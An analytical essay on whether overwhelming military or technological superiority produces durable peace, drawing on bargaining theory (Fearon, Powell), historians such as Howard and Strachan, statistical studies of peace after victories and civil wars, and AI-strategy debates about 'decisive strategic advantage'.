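# Does Decisive Technological Superiority Produce Durable Peace or Lasting Resistance?

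## What counts as decisive superiority and as lasting peace

Decisive technological superiority is a lead in military technology large enough that the weaker side cannot win open battle. European armies had it over many of the peoples they conquered in the nineteenth century, and the United States had it over Iraq in 1991 and 2003. It usually brings a decisive victory, which leaves the loser unable to continue organised conventional fighting. Some defeated governments and peoples accept the outcome and never challenge it again. Others turn to insurgency, armed resistance by fighters who hide among civilians or in difficult terrain and avoid open battle. Some defeated states rebuild and return as rivals. Historians use the term revanchism for a defeated state's policy of recovering lost territory or standing, by force if needed.

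Historians, political scientists and strategists have mostly studied these outcomes separately. Over the past decade or so, writers on artificial intelligence have also asked whether the first state to build a very advanced AI system could dominate all the others, and for how long. All of these writers draw on much the same history, often the same few wars, and disagree sharply about its lessons. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because they use words like "decisive", "win" and "peace" to mean different things.

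### When a victory is final

In the first chapter of *On War* (1832), the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz warned that a war's outcome is not always final, because the defeated state often sees the outcome as only a passing evil that later political circumstances may put right.

In *How do wars end?*, the military historian Hew Strachan (2026) describes several famous victories that settled little beyond the battle itself. The Duke of Marlborough won at Blenheim in 1704, but the War of the Spanish Succession continued for another nine years. Frederick the Great beat the Austrians at Leuthen in 1757, but the Seven Years War lasted until 1763. Strachan argues that when an eighteenth-century battle did settle a quarrel, it was because both sides believed the outcome conferred legal rights. Ending the dispute therefore depended on the loser sharing that convention, not just on the winner's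 superior force.

H. A. Calahan, quoted in *American Foreign Relations*, wrote that "peace is made by the vanquished." The British historian Michael Howard developed this idea in his essay "When Are Wars Decisive?", which set two conditions for a war to be decisive. The defeated nation must accept that it has lost and see no chance of reversing the result in the foreseeable future. It must also come to terms with its defeat, which depends on the victors treating it, sooner or later, as a partner in organising the new international system. A settlement that ignores the loser's fears, interests and honour, the three causes of war Howard took from Thucydides, will probably solve nothing for some time. Howard allowed one alternative, conquest followed by prolonged occupation. A victor unwilling to stay needs a government in the defeated country that will carry out the terms and can make them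 acceptable to its people.

Better weapons can make a new war look hopeless to the loser, at least while the lead lasts, but they cannot make the loser feel like a partner and may alienate it. Lasting peace therefore depends largely on whether hopelessness alone can prevent war, and for how long. Bargaining theorists would add that even a willing loser may be hard to trust because of the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war can fail when one side will later have the power and motive to break it.

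Strachan uses Clausewitz's division of a country at war into government, army and people to point out that each may be ready for peace at a different time. Several European rulers came to terms with Napoleon after losing battles, while their subjects, who had to live under French occupation, took up arms. Strachan also borrows a distinction from international relations between conflict termination, when the fighting stops, and conflict resolution, which removes the causes of the war and the hostility it has bred. A decisive victory is good evidence of termination between the armies but rather weak evidence of resolution.

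### What a victor may want

A victor may want to destroy an army, to rule a population, or to keep a defeated state from trying again.

Technological superiority helps most with destroying an army. An army has to gather men, vehicles, ships and command posts to fight, which gives targets to the side with better sensors and longer range. The task also ends once the enemy's formations have broken up, and the victor's lead can then shrink without those formations returning.

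Ruling a population is different from defeating it. The victor needs people to pay taxes, obey officials and report the neighbour who hides a rifle, every day for as long as it rules. It can punish disobedience with weapons, but must first find out whom to punish. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that great asymmetries in wealth and arms do not suffice to subjugate a weaker polity, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, somewhere between tens and hundreds of people with stone-age tools, have met most attempts at contact with violence. The example is limited evidence because, as Mateusz concedes, outsiders have never had much reason to persist. But it does show that the ability to destroy a population differs from the ability to govern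 it, since any modern navy could kill everyone on the island in an afternoon and that capacity would be useless for governing them.

The main difficulty in keeping a defeated state from trying again is doing so over time. The victor can maintain its lead, keep troops and inspectors in place, or offer terms that the loser comes to prefer to revenge. Superiority at the time of victory lets the victor choose among these options but guarantees none of them. The lead can shrink through diffusion, the spread of a military technology to others by copying, purchase, theft or independent invention. The will to use the lead may also fade, since a generation that did not fight the war has to pay for enforcing its result.

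Success at one of these aims can also hurt the others. An occupying army may control a country but give its people a new reason to fight. A victor who withdraws avoids that but leaves the loser free to rearm. A victor who destroys the enemy state may leave nobody with the authority to sign a peace and enforce it.

Writers who argue over whether superiority "works" often confuse beating an army with ruling a country. One cites the collapse of the Iraqi army in 1991, within a hundred hours of the start of the ground offensive, and concludes that a large enough technological lead decides wars. Another cites the Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan in 2021 and concludes that it does not. They could agree on every fact about both wars, because they are judging superiority by different aims.

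### Peace and subjection

Durable peace, in a sense that a historian can check, means no return to large-scale violence between the same parties, whether between states or inside the defeated country. A claim of durable peace is vague unless it specifies a number of years. Even then, this is a thin notion of peace, usually called negative peace. In a passage from *The Invention of Peace* (2000), reproduced in *Reflections on War and Peace*, Howard traces it to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, for whom peace was a period when war was neither imminent nor under way. Howard adds that it is often the best people can get.

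A conquered population that hates its rulers but cannot rise against them meets this definition. Absurdly, so does a population that no longer exists. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, killed or enslaved its inhabitants and never had to fight them again. Strachan accepts Hobbes's point that order needs force behind it, but notes that this presumes the state uses its force wisely and in the interests of the whole community, and on that reading peace requires justice.

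The practical difference between peace and subjection appears when the victor's garrison leaves or the loser regains the means to fight. If the quiet lasts, the loser had in some sense accepted the result; otherwise, the victor had been maintaining it by continued force. This test works only after the fact, because the two look the same during a calm occupation.

Subjection can be stable, and empires have maintained it for centuries. A victor who cares only about security may be content with it. But maintaining it is a continuing expense, and a long calm under foreign rule is at least as much evidence of the rulers' strength as of the consent of the ruled.

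### Decisive strategic advantage, with and without "indefinitely"

Writers on AI call the most extreme form of superiority a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA). The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead, in technology and in other respects, that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". Mateusz argues that better-known phrases amount to the same thing, including "robust military superiority", used by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and "decisive economic and military advantage", used by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee.

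*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, uses a later, stricter definition from a forthcoming work by Coates. Under that definition, a state must be able to get the results it wants in every domain of power and "to sustain that position indefinitely".

With that last condition, Coates's definition differs from Bostrom's, which lets one ask whether a state that gained a DSA would keep it. Under Coates's definition, a state that dominated the world for thirty years and then lost its grip never had a DSA at all. Anyone who uses this definition therefore assumes the durability that the history of victors puts in doubt. That is acceptable as long as whoever predicts a DSA also shows why it would last. Patell and Guest report that Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to yield one. The two senses are easy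 to confuse. Patell and Guest adopt the stricter definition but later say that adversaries might expect an American DSA to be only temporary, which makes sense under Bostrom's definition but is a contradiction under Coates's.

Bostrom's idea also carries some suggestion of permanence. Nine years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom suggested that a power with a decisive lead in AI could create such an order by using its superiority to stop others from catching up. Whether the order would last is a separate question. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to suppress challenges from within. *The three main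 doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also treats permanence as a separate claim, that beyond a certain point the leader can maintain or even widen its lead indefinitely, and calls this plausible.

Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers a more testable definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if it has the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop its own. Bostrom had separated having an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale combines them because a capability nobody would ever use can hardly be decisive, and gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99 per cent of humanity, which a terrorist group might be willing to use but a democracy would not. The definition has the merit of naming a mechanism, in which the leader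 actively holds rivals back. It is also demanding, because the political will has to survive every change of government for as long as the advantage is supposed to last.

The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* cautions that the concept is relative to its time, so a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, perhaps requiring safety from future attacks as well as present ones. A state that could ruin every other country would not dominate the world until it also governed those countries and kept them from recovering.

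### Problems of evidence

Cases usually become famous because of their outcomes. In *The Fifteen Decisive Battles of the World* (1851), Edward Creasy picked battles he thought had shaped his own society, so his list cannot show how often a crushing victory had no lasting effect. Present-day arguments tend to have the opposite bias, because Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq come to mind for having gone wrong. Both approaches miss cases in which a weak state sees it cannot win and gives way without fighting. Such submission may be the purest effect of superiority, but it leaves no war to count.

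Systematic datasets, on which the statistical studies of peace after victory rely, avoid some of this, but their compilers still had to decide who won each war. In a standard 1972 handbook, Melvin Small and J. David Singer labelled victors and vanquished in all but one of fifty wars between states and forty-three "extra-systemic" wars, which states fought against opponents outside the state system. *American Foreign Relations*, by contrast, describes a marked trend in the late twentieth century towards stalemates, withdrawals and negotiated endings. It criticises Charles Kegley and Gregory Raymond's *How Nations Make Peace* (1999), which covers only wars with a clear winner and loser, for drawing attention to what are now relatively few cases. That criticism matters less for a study of overwhelming superiority, where clear winners are the subject, but it still limits how widely the findings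 apply.

A victory does not always cause the peace that follows it. Europe avoided another general war for almost a century after Waterloo, and nineteenth-century soldiers took this as proof that a decisive battle could bring lasting peace. Strachan instead credits the fear of revolution and the memory of what French armies had done in twenty-three years of war.

A short period of peace is weak evidence that a settlement will last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of settlement breaks down on average once in forty years and another once in a hundred, each at a constant risk. The chance of ten years without war is then about 78 per cent for the fragile settlement and 90 per cent for the sturdy one, so a peaceful decade hardly helps to tell them apart. Over fifty years the chances are about 29 and 61 per cent, so even half a century of peace favours the sturdy settlement by only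 about two to one. The risk is also probably not constant. A disarmed state cannot start a war until it has rebuilt its forces, so the first years after a crushing defeat are likely to be peaceful whether or not the loser has accepted the settlement.

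## Why a crushing defeat can settle a dispute or leave it open

A defeated state that has rebuilt its forces can start another war. Whether it wants to depends on what it could win and on whether the victor offers better terms first. Political scientists often study such choices by treating war as a "failure of bargaining" (Lake and Wan 2025, *Paradigm Shift*). They developed the theory mainly to explain how wars begin, but much of the reasoning also applies to peace settlements, which are bargains that either side can abandon.

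### The bargaining range

The American political scientist James Fearon gave the standard version of this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that war is puzzling because, whatever each side holds when the fighting stops, both would have done better to agree on that division at the start and avoid the losses of fighting. Most earlier explanations, he argued, had missed this puzzle. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to reach a deal that both would have preferred, as well as why one side expected to profit from fighting.

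In Fearon's illustration, two people bargain over $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for them than a fight.

The same reasoning applies to a victor and a loser who might fight again. Suppose the winner of a new war would take the whole of a disputed prize worth 1. The victor of the last war would win the new one with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses worth a on the victor and b on the loser. War is then worth p − a to the victor and 1 − p − b to the loser. The victor prefers any share above p − a to fighting. The loser, who keeps the rest, prefers peace as long as the victor's share is below p + b. The shares between these limits form the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting would inflict any losses.

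Fearon needed three assumptions for this result: there is one true p, even if the two sides estimate it differently; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the prize is divisible. The costs a and b measure the pain of war relative to the value of the prize, so a people fighting for its independence may have a very small b even if it expects terrible casualties.

### What a one-sided victory makes clear

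The main argument that crushing victories bring peace is that they remove doubt about p, the probability that one side would win. If both people in Fearon's example felt sure of winning, each would insist on at least $80, and no split of the $100 would satisfy both. Rational states could avoid this by sharing what they know about their forces, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or to hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. A collapse on the battlefield is more convincing evidence than a diplomat's claims because it is much harder to fake or explain away.

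*Bargaining and War* (Wagner, 2000) took this further by treating fighting as part of bargaining, not an alternative to it. According to its abstract, nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop, not because they can no longer fight. On this view, even a very one-sided war ends when the loser decides to stop, and the victor's weapons matter because they affect that decision.

Some statistical evidence supports the argument. Suzanne Werner argued in 1999 that peace breaks down when former enemies have reason to renegotiate its terms. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires were more likely to last after wars in which the battles had consistently gone one way. Ceasefires reached under third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail, perhaps because the fighting stopped before the two sides could learn what terms to expect. The finding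 about one-sided wars fits the idea that losers learn their chances from defeat, but it would also appear if badly beaten states were simply too weak to try again for a long time.

A rout is good evidence of p, the probability of victory, in open battle. It is poor evidence of how the same two sides would fare in an insurgency, where the loser's chances may be far better. It also doesn't reveal b, the loser's tolerance for suffering, and Fearon showed that uncertainty about b can cause war even when both sides agree on p.

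Suppose the victor's chance of winning a new war, p, is 0.9 and its cost of fighting is 0.1, so that the war is worth 0.8 to it. The loser's cost is either 0.1 or 0.02, and the victor does not know which. A loser with the higher cost would accept losing everything, but one with the lower cost would fight if the victor took more than 0.92. Taking 0.92 therefore ensures peace. Taking everything gives the victor 1 if the loser gives in and 0.8 if it fights, which is better on average as long as the chance of facing the lower-cost loser is below 40 per cent. If better weapons cut the victor's cost to 0.02, that threshold rises to about 67 per cent. A technological lead can thus make resistance more likely as well as more hopeless, because a victor with a lower cost of fighting has less reason to be moderate.

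Fearon suggests that a small state or group may also fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, and gives the Finns and the Chechens as examples. That reputation helps in later disputes, when the stronger side remembers its losses in the last war.

### When the loser recovers

Now suppose a settlement gives the victor 0.9 of the prize. The victor's chance of winning a new war is 0.9, and each side's cost of fighting is 0.1 of the prize's value. Neither side gains by fighting as long as the victor's share is between 0.8 and 1.0, so the settlement holds at first. The loser then rearms, finds allies or copies the victor's weapons, and the victor's chance of winning falls while the terms stay the same.

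| Victor's chance in a new war | Victor's shares that both prefer to war | Value of war to the loser | Loser's share under the old terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The loser can gain by fighting even while it is still the weaker side. War becomes better for it than the old terms once the victor's chance of winning drops below 0.8, though at that point the loser would still expect to lose about four times in five. If the victor's chance drops to 0.6, the loser would get three times as much from a war, on average, as from the old terms.

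Moderate terms last longer. Had the victor taken 0.8 at the outset, the loser would have had no reason to fight until the victor's chance of winning fell below 0.7. Had it taken everything, any recovery would have made war worthwhile for the loser. Moderate terms can therefore keep the peace even if the loser feels no gratitude. But if the victor gives back land or industry, the loser may recover faster, which would offset some of the added safety. The victor can also raise the loser's cost of fighting. If a new war would cost the loser 0.4, the old terms would hold even if the victor's chance of winning fell to 0.6. A victor able to threaten great destruction can therefore keep terms that its chance of winning no longer justifies.

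The political scientist Robert Powell (1996) had already reached a more general version of this result. When the division of benefits roughly matches the distribution of power, neither state is willing to use force. As the gap widens, the probability of war generally rises. Powell noted that this resembles Robert Gilpin's account of the great wars between leading powers, in which states fight over a division that the dominant state imposed after the previous such war.

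The gap does not by itself explain a war, however. In the last row of the table, the victor could offer to reduce its share from 0.9 to 0.7. The loser would have no reason to refuse, and the victor would be better off than with the 0.5 it could expect from fighting. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that, in the simple model, a satisfied state that knows its opponent's strength always prefers a concession, however large, to a costly war. The loser's recovery should then lead to a revised treaty.

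One reason a defeated state that recovers may not get better terms without fighting is that the stronger side does not believe it has recovered. Fearon describes a similar problem before the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan, though that war was not a rematch. Russian leaders were confident of winning and offered no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the balance of forces but could not use it to persuade the Russians, who had no reason to trust Japanese claims. Proving them would have meant revealing the plan of attack. A victor used to thinking of its old enemy as beaten may be especially slow to notice a recovery, although open rearmament partly solves this problem.

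### Why the victor may strike again

The victor may also see the loser recovering and attack before the recovery is complete. Suppose the prize now yields a benefit of 1 every year, and both sides value next year's benefits at d times this year's. A new war gives whoever wins it the whole prize permanently, but it costs the victor a and the loser b every year afterward because the destruction is permanent. The loser's chance of winning is q1 this year and q2 in every later year.

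If the victor attacks now, it expects 1 − q1 − a a year, a total of (1 − q1 − a)/(1 − d). If it waits, it can at best have the whole prize this year. From next year the loser could get q2 − b a year by fighting and will not settle for less, so the victor can keep at most 1 − q2 + b. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(1 − q2 + b)/(1 − d). Comparing the two totals and simplifying, the victor does better to attack whenever

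d·q2 − q1 > a + d·b.

In one example, the loser's chance will rise from 0.1 to 0.5, d is 0.9 and both costs are 0.1. The left side is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, which exceeds the right side, 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, so the victor attacks. The total value to the victor is 8.0 from war now and at most 6.4 from waiting.

Both sides would be better off with a deal than a war. If the victor took 0.85 of the prize every year, it would have 8.5 in total and the loser 1.5, whereas the loser expects nothing from a war fought now. But next year the loser could get 0.4 a year by fighting, so it would have no reason to go on accepting 0.15. Even a sincere promise to do so is therefore not credible, which is the commitment problem. Fearon stresses that the declining side, here the victor, attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it fears being attacked later.

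The speed of the loser's recovery matters as much as its size. With these numbers, the victor tolerates a rise in the loser's chance of winning to about 0.32 in one year, and attacks if it expects more. If that chance climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 over seven years, the victor does slightly better by waiting, provided it takes the whole prize in the meantime. Powell found the same pattern across several kinds of conflict, with bargaining breaking down when power shifts are both large and fast.

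The result also depends on whether the losses from war happen once or last. Fearon counted them once, which gives a much lower threshold for attack. Even if the victor's losses equaled a full year's prize, the right-hand side of Fearon's condition would be only 0.01 in this example. Powell's version, in which the destruction lasts, seems more plausible for wars that wreck cities and industry. Fearon's may fit a brief campaign by a side with far better weapons, and such a victor would then have a motive to attack at very modest signs that its enemy was recovering.

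The loser can sometimes remove that motive by giving up the sources of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its own power to avoid attack. For a defeated state, this would mean accepting arms limits and inspectors, as the Allies required of Germany after 1918. But disarmament creates another commitment problem. Suppose a defeated army still has a 0.3 chance of winning a prize worth 1 and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so that fighting on is worth 0.2. The victor offers it 0.3 of the prize if it hands over its weapons. Once it disarms, its chance of winning falls to 0.05 and the victor can take everything back. The army expects this, so it keeps its weapons and fights.

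Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the gains to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell summarises an analysis of such cases by Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, which found that if each small concession shifts the military odds only slightly, the stronger side can take a little at a time and the weaker side never finds it worthwhile to fight. War requires a concession that changes the odds abruptly. In one version of the model, Powell calculated that the probability of winning must shift by at least 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the prize. Giving up a few villages would rarely shift the odds that much, but giving up an army almost certainly would. A victor who wants a peaceful surrender may therefore do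 better to disarm the loser in stages.

The model of preventive attack also has a serious gap, since it assumes that a new war settles the dispute for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticised theories of this type for explaining why fighting starts but not how it makes peace possible again. They argue that destruction can do this by leaving less to gain from further fighting. A victor who bombs a recovering enemy without conquering it, as in the air strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026, may only delay the enemy's recovery. If each strike loses the victor a year's worth of the prize and a peaceful concession would lose it 0.4 of that every year, then, ignoring discounting, strikes are worthwhile only if each one sets the enemy back by more than two and a half years. The same calculation applies to proposals to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

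Powell describes another motive for attack, which does not depend on recovery. Keeping an enemy deterred costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying forever. If neither side gains much by attacking first and both care enough about the future, at least one of them prefers war when fighting would destroy less than the two together spend on arms. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles of his fear that the indefinite cost of deterrence "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States paid that cost for decades and fought no such war, so states can resist the temptation, at least against an enemy that can do great damage in return.

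### Leaders, thrones and revenge

So far the loser has been treated as a single actor that weighs the whole country's gains and losses, but members of real governments do not share these equally. Powell models a state with two factions, in which the leader's faction takes most of the national income but may lose power.

In an example of that model with invented numbers, a losing state has a 0.1 chance of winning if it fights on, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Whichever faction is in power takes 90 per cent of what the state has. The leader has a 0.3 chance of staying in power after accepting the victor's terms, but 0.9 after a victory. The country as a whole does better by settling if it keeps at least 0.09 of the prize. The leader needs about 0.22 to be personally better off, but the victor would give up at most 0.19 to avoid fighting. The war therefore continues, even though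 some terms would suit both countries. A deal becomes possible only if the losing state's chance of winning falls below about 0.08. Overwhelming superiority does help, but it has to be greater than the national interest alone would suggest.

The reverse also happens, when a government accepts terms that its followers reject. The subjects who took up arms against Napoleon after their rulers had made peace had their own view of the odds and their own tolerance for suffering, so they could prefer fighting to a settlement their rulers accepted. Werner and Yuen's evidence on ceasefires after one-sided battles is reassuring mainly about the parties that signed them. A victor who destroys the loser's government may have to deal with many small groups, none of which can make promises for the others.

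Some prizes are also hard to divide. Many who fight over a defeated nation believe that it either governs itself or does not. This need not matter when the victor's chance of winning a war is 0.9, because the bargaining range of 0.8 to 1.0 includes total victory. When the chance is 0.6, the range is 0.5 to 0.7, which excludes both total victory and total loss. Fearon doubts that prizes are often truly indivisible, since states can add money or other issues to the bargain and princes once bought and sold whole provinces, but he concedes that nationalism has made such trades harder. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for agreement. The two sides could draw lots, with a 0.6 chance for the victor, and each would expect more than it would from war. But whoever lost the draw would still have an army and a reason to use it, so Powell regards indivisibility as one more commitment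 problem. The logic is correct, but few victors would risk a conquered province on a lottery, and a defeated people might find the offer insulting.

Revenge is harder to fit into the model. The lecture notes *Rationalist Theories of War* set aside "expressive" wars, which people fight because they want the fighting itself, and Fearon makes the same exception. The model can still represent this desire as a benefit that offsets the loser's cost, b. If the loser wants revenge badly enough, b becomes negative and the range of possible deals shrinks. When the victor's cost is 0.1, a deal remains possible until the loser's desire to fight outweighs its own suffering by 0.1. When the victor's cost is 0.02, a margin of 0.02 is enough to rule out a deal, because a victor who loses so little by fighting will concede almost nothing to avoid it.

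A defeated state may care a great deal about matters of honour, such as its flag, its courts or a seat at the peace conference, and the victor need not give up much to grant them. Including them in the peace terms gives the loser more to lose from a new war without changing the victor's share of the territory. This may be what Michael Howard's advice to treat the defeated as partners means in practice. Such concessions work best when the loser's grievance is humiliation, and much less well when the loser wants the land back or wants the victor to suffer.

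## How long peace has lasted after decisive victories

Scholars can partly test with statistics whether a victor does better to treat the defeated as partners or to hold them down, because states have fought and settled often enough to compare what followed. In "Peace by Empire?" (1984), an article on conflicts between states from 1816 to 1976, the political scientist Zeev Maoz compared two views. On one view, relations stay calm when the winner dictates the new state of affairs and the loser is too weak to challenge it. On the other, a winner who wants a long peace should demand less than it could take, because harsh terms make the loser want to overturn them.

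Bargaining theory is consistent with both durable peace and lasting resistance, since harsh terms are dangerous only if the loser recovers. The theory cannot predict how often losers recover.

### Outcomes and settlements

Scholars who count conflicts record both the outcome and the settlement of each one. The outcome is the military result: one side won, one side yielded, or neither prevailed. The settlement is how the two sides arrived at the arrangements after the conflict. Following Maoz, a settlement is imposed if one side dictates those arrangements and negotiated if the two sides bargain over them, and some conflicts end with no settlement. For example, a navy that drives off a neighbour's patrol boats and leaves without making demands has won a victory without a settlement.

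In *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008) examined how both the settlement and the outcome of a dispute affected the length of the peace that followed, using 2,973 militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. Peace lasted longest after imposed settlements, while the outcome had no significant effect.

Their method was survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here it measures how long a spell of peace lasts before the same two states have another dispute. Many spells were still going when the data stopped, and survival analysis counts each of these as having lasted at least that long. Dropping them would exclude the most successful cases, and treating the last year of data as their end would make them look shorter than they were. At every point, the method compares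 the spells that broke down with all those that had held until then. This gives the hazard, the risk that a peace fails now given that it has held so far.

In a common version, the Cox model, the hazard is h(t) = h0(t) × exp(βx). Here h0(t) is a baseline risk that all spells of peace share and that may rise or fall over time. If x is 1 for an imposed settlement and 0 otherwise, exp(β) is the hazard ratio, the factor by which an imposed settlement multiplies the risk. A ratio of 2 doubles the risk at every moment, but it does not necessarily double the share of settlements that fail. If 75 per cent of peace settlements in one group last ten years, about 56 per cent will do so in a group with twice the hazard, so the share that fail rises from 25 to about 44 per cent.

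Quackenbush and Venteicher found no effect of victory with the settlement held fixed, but victory may still contribute to peace. A state usually has to win before it can dictate terms, so part of victory's effect may come through the settlement, and their analysis leaves that part out. Their result does suggest that winning without a settlement does little to make peace last, so a demonstration of superior weapons may not be enough.

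The result is also somewhat at odds with Werner and Yuen's finding that ceasefires last longer after one-sided wars. The difference between the samples may explain this, since militarised disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars, and a loser learns much less about its chances from a naval stand-off than from the destruction of its army.

Peterson and Quackenbush (2010), in *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal*, studied disputes from 1885 to 2000 and found that trade between former enemies prolonged peace after imposed settlements but had no overall effect after negotiated ones or where there was no settlement. They suggest a link to "peace by empire", since the Dutch, British and American commercial empires readily used force to open markets. If they are right, a dictated peace may last partly because the victor forced the loser into trade that the loser later found worth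 keeping.

### The record of civil wars

More of the statistical work on victory concerns civil wars. These are an imperfect guide to conquest by a foreign power, but they show what happens when a defeated side has to live under its opponent. They also last far longer, with a median of about seven years since 1945 compared with under three months for wars between states, according to Fearon and David Laitin's *Civil war termination*.

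In the 1990s Wagner argued that peace should be more stable after a victory than after a negotiated settlement, because the loser would have little capacity left to restart the war. The strategist Edward Luttwak went further in his 1999 article "Give War a Chance", blaming outside intervention for preventing wars from reaching their natural end. Monica Duffy Toft tested the argument more fully in *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), using data on civil wars since 1940. Holding other features of the wars at their averages, she estimated that victory lowered the chance of a new war by about 24 percentage points compared with all other endings, and that a negotiated settlement raised it by about 27.

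Caplan and Hoeffler (2017), in *Why peace endures*, studied 205 periods of peace that began between 1990 and 2013. The third large count is Joakim Kreutz's *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace* (2015), a briefing paper for the German Development Institute. All three found that peace was most stable after victories, though they measured stability differently.

| | Toft | Kreutz | Caplan and Hoeffler |
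|---|---|---|---|
| Wars that ended in | 1940–2002 | 1946–2012 | 1990–2013 |
| Minimum deaths | 1,000 a year on average | 25 a year | 25 a year |
| What the figures below show | Share of wars that restarted | Share still at peace after ten years | Risk of renewed fighting, with victory set at 1 |
| Victory | 12% | 61% | 1 |
| Peace agreement | 22% | 48% | 2.1 |
| Ceasefire | 31% | 47% | 3.6 |
| No clear ending | not counted | 31% | 4.1 |

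Peace looks much more durable in Toft's data than in the other two datasets. Only 19 of her 117 wars restarted, compared with 94 of 205 in Caplan and Hoeffler's data. They count a peace as ended by a new conflict with 30 deaths, which Toft does not. Toft also treated a war as over only after five years without violence, which should exclude most early collapses. In Caplan and Hoeffler's data, a third of all peaces failed within five years.

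The size of victory's advantage is uncertain too. In Caplan and Hoeffler's main estimate, which combines peace agreements and ceasefires, the risk of renewed war is 2.76 times as high after these settlements as after victories. Kreutz's percentages for victories and peace agreements would imply a ratio of only about 1.5 if the two risks stayed in proportion over time. Toft's figures rest on few cases. Five of 23 negotiated settlements failed, in Angola, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines and Sudan. If two of those five had held, the raw failure rates for settlements and victories would have been almost the same.

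Caplan and Hoeffler acknowledged that their result was fragile. When they added a variable for ethnic conflict, missing data cut the sample to about 130 peace spells, and settlements no longer differed significantly from victories. The result also disappeared when they ran their original model on the smaller sample, so the change came from the lost cases, not from ethnicity. The result held in a sample of 178 spells with income data.

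They also found that victory's advantage over a settlement depended on whether United Nations peacekeepers were present. Without peacekeepers, the risk of renewed war was about 2.7 times as high after a settlement as after a victory. With them, it was about 44 per cent lower than after a victory. Only 20 settlements had peacekeepers, and the UN may choose places where it expects to succeed, although Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases. Fortna also found that peace was quite stable after a decisive victory by either side. But in her analysis of the years after the Cold War, as Caplan and Hoeffler report it, the outcome of the war was not statistically significant.

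The most direct challenge comes from Gromes and Ranft's *Preventing Civil War Recurrence* (2021), which applied survival analysis to the same question and found that peace agreements were as strongly associated with lasting peace as military victories were. Gromes's 2025 book, *Sustaining Peace After Civil War*, looks beyond the type of ending to the balance of military power between the former enemies, the extent of political compromise and the presence of peacekeepers. *Beyond Victory and Peace*, an April 2026 conference paper, divides war endings into finer types to see which predict renewed war.

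A broader measure of peace can reverse the ranking of victories and negotiated settlements. The Swedish peace researcher Peter Wallensteen counted respect for human dignity, physical security and predictability as parts of a lasting peace. According to the Kroc Institute's *New Book Examines Conditions for Lasting Peace*, he found that negotiated settlements were more likely than victories to produce peaceful conditions. Toft, Kreutz, and Caplan and Hoeffler measured only negative peace, meaning the absence of war.

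### When rebels win

Toft argues that peace is more likely to last after rebel victories than after government victories. War returned after 2 of 33 rebel victories and 8 of 48 government victories. In her statistical models, rebel victories were significantly associated with lasting peace, but government victories alone were not. *Peace through Security*, her earlier working paper, explains the difference by arguing that lasting peace needs both the threat of harm and the promise of benefit. Any victor can threaten harm, but victorious rebels more often offered benefits to the people they had defeated. She notes that victorious governments tended to treat surviving rebels very harshly, and that exile or prison was often the best those rebels could expect.

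This is close to Maoz's prudence in victory and would be important if it held up, but the evidence is thin. If it made no difference which side had won, a split at least as favourable to the rebels as 2 against 8 would still occur by chance about one time in seven. Toft's models control for other differences between the wars, which helps, but the number of failures is still small.

Caplan and Hoeffler found the opposite. The risk of renewed war after a government victory was less than a quarter of the risk after a settlement, and rebel victories were no safer than settlements. Caplan and Hoeffler suggest this may be because rebel movements are more likely to splinter after winning. But they had only nine rebel victories, and the difference between the two kinds of victor was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Toft's data also go back to 1940 and include ten colonial wars. Rebels who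 expel a foreign ruler do not have to live with it afterward, so their victories may last for reasons that have little to do with generosity.

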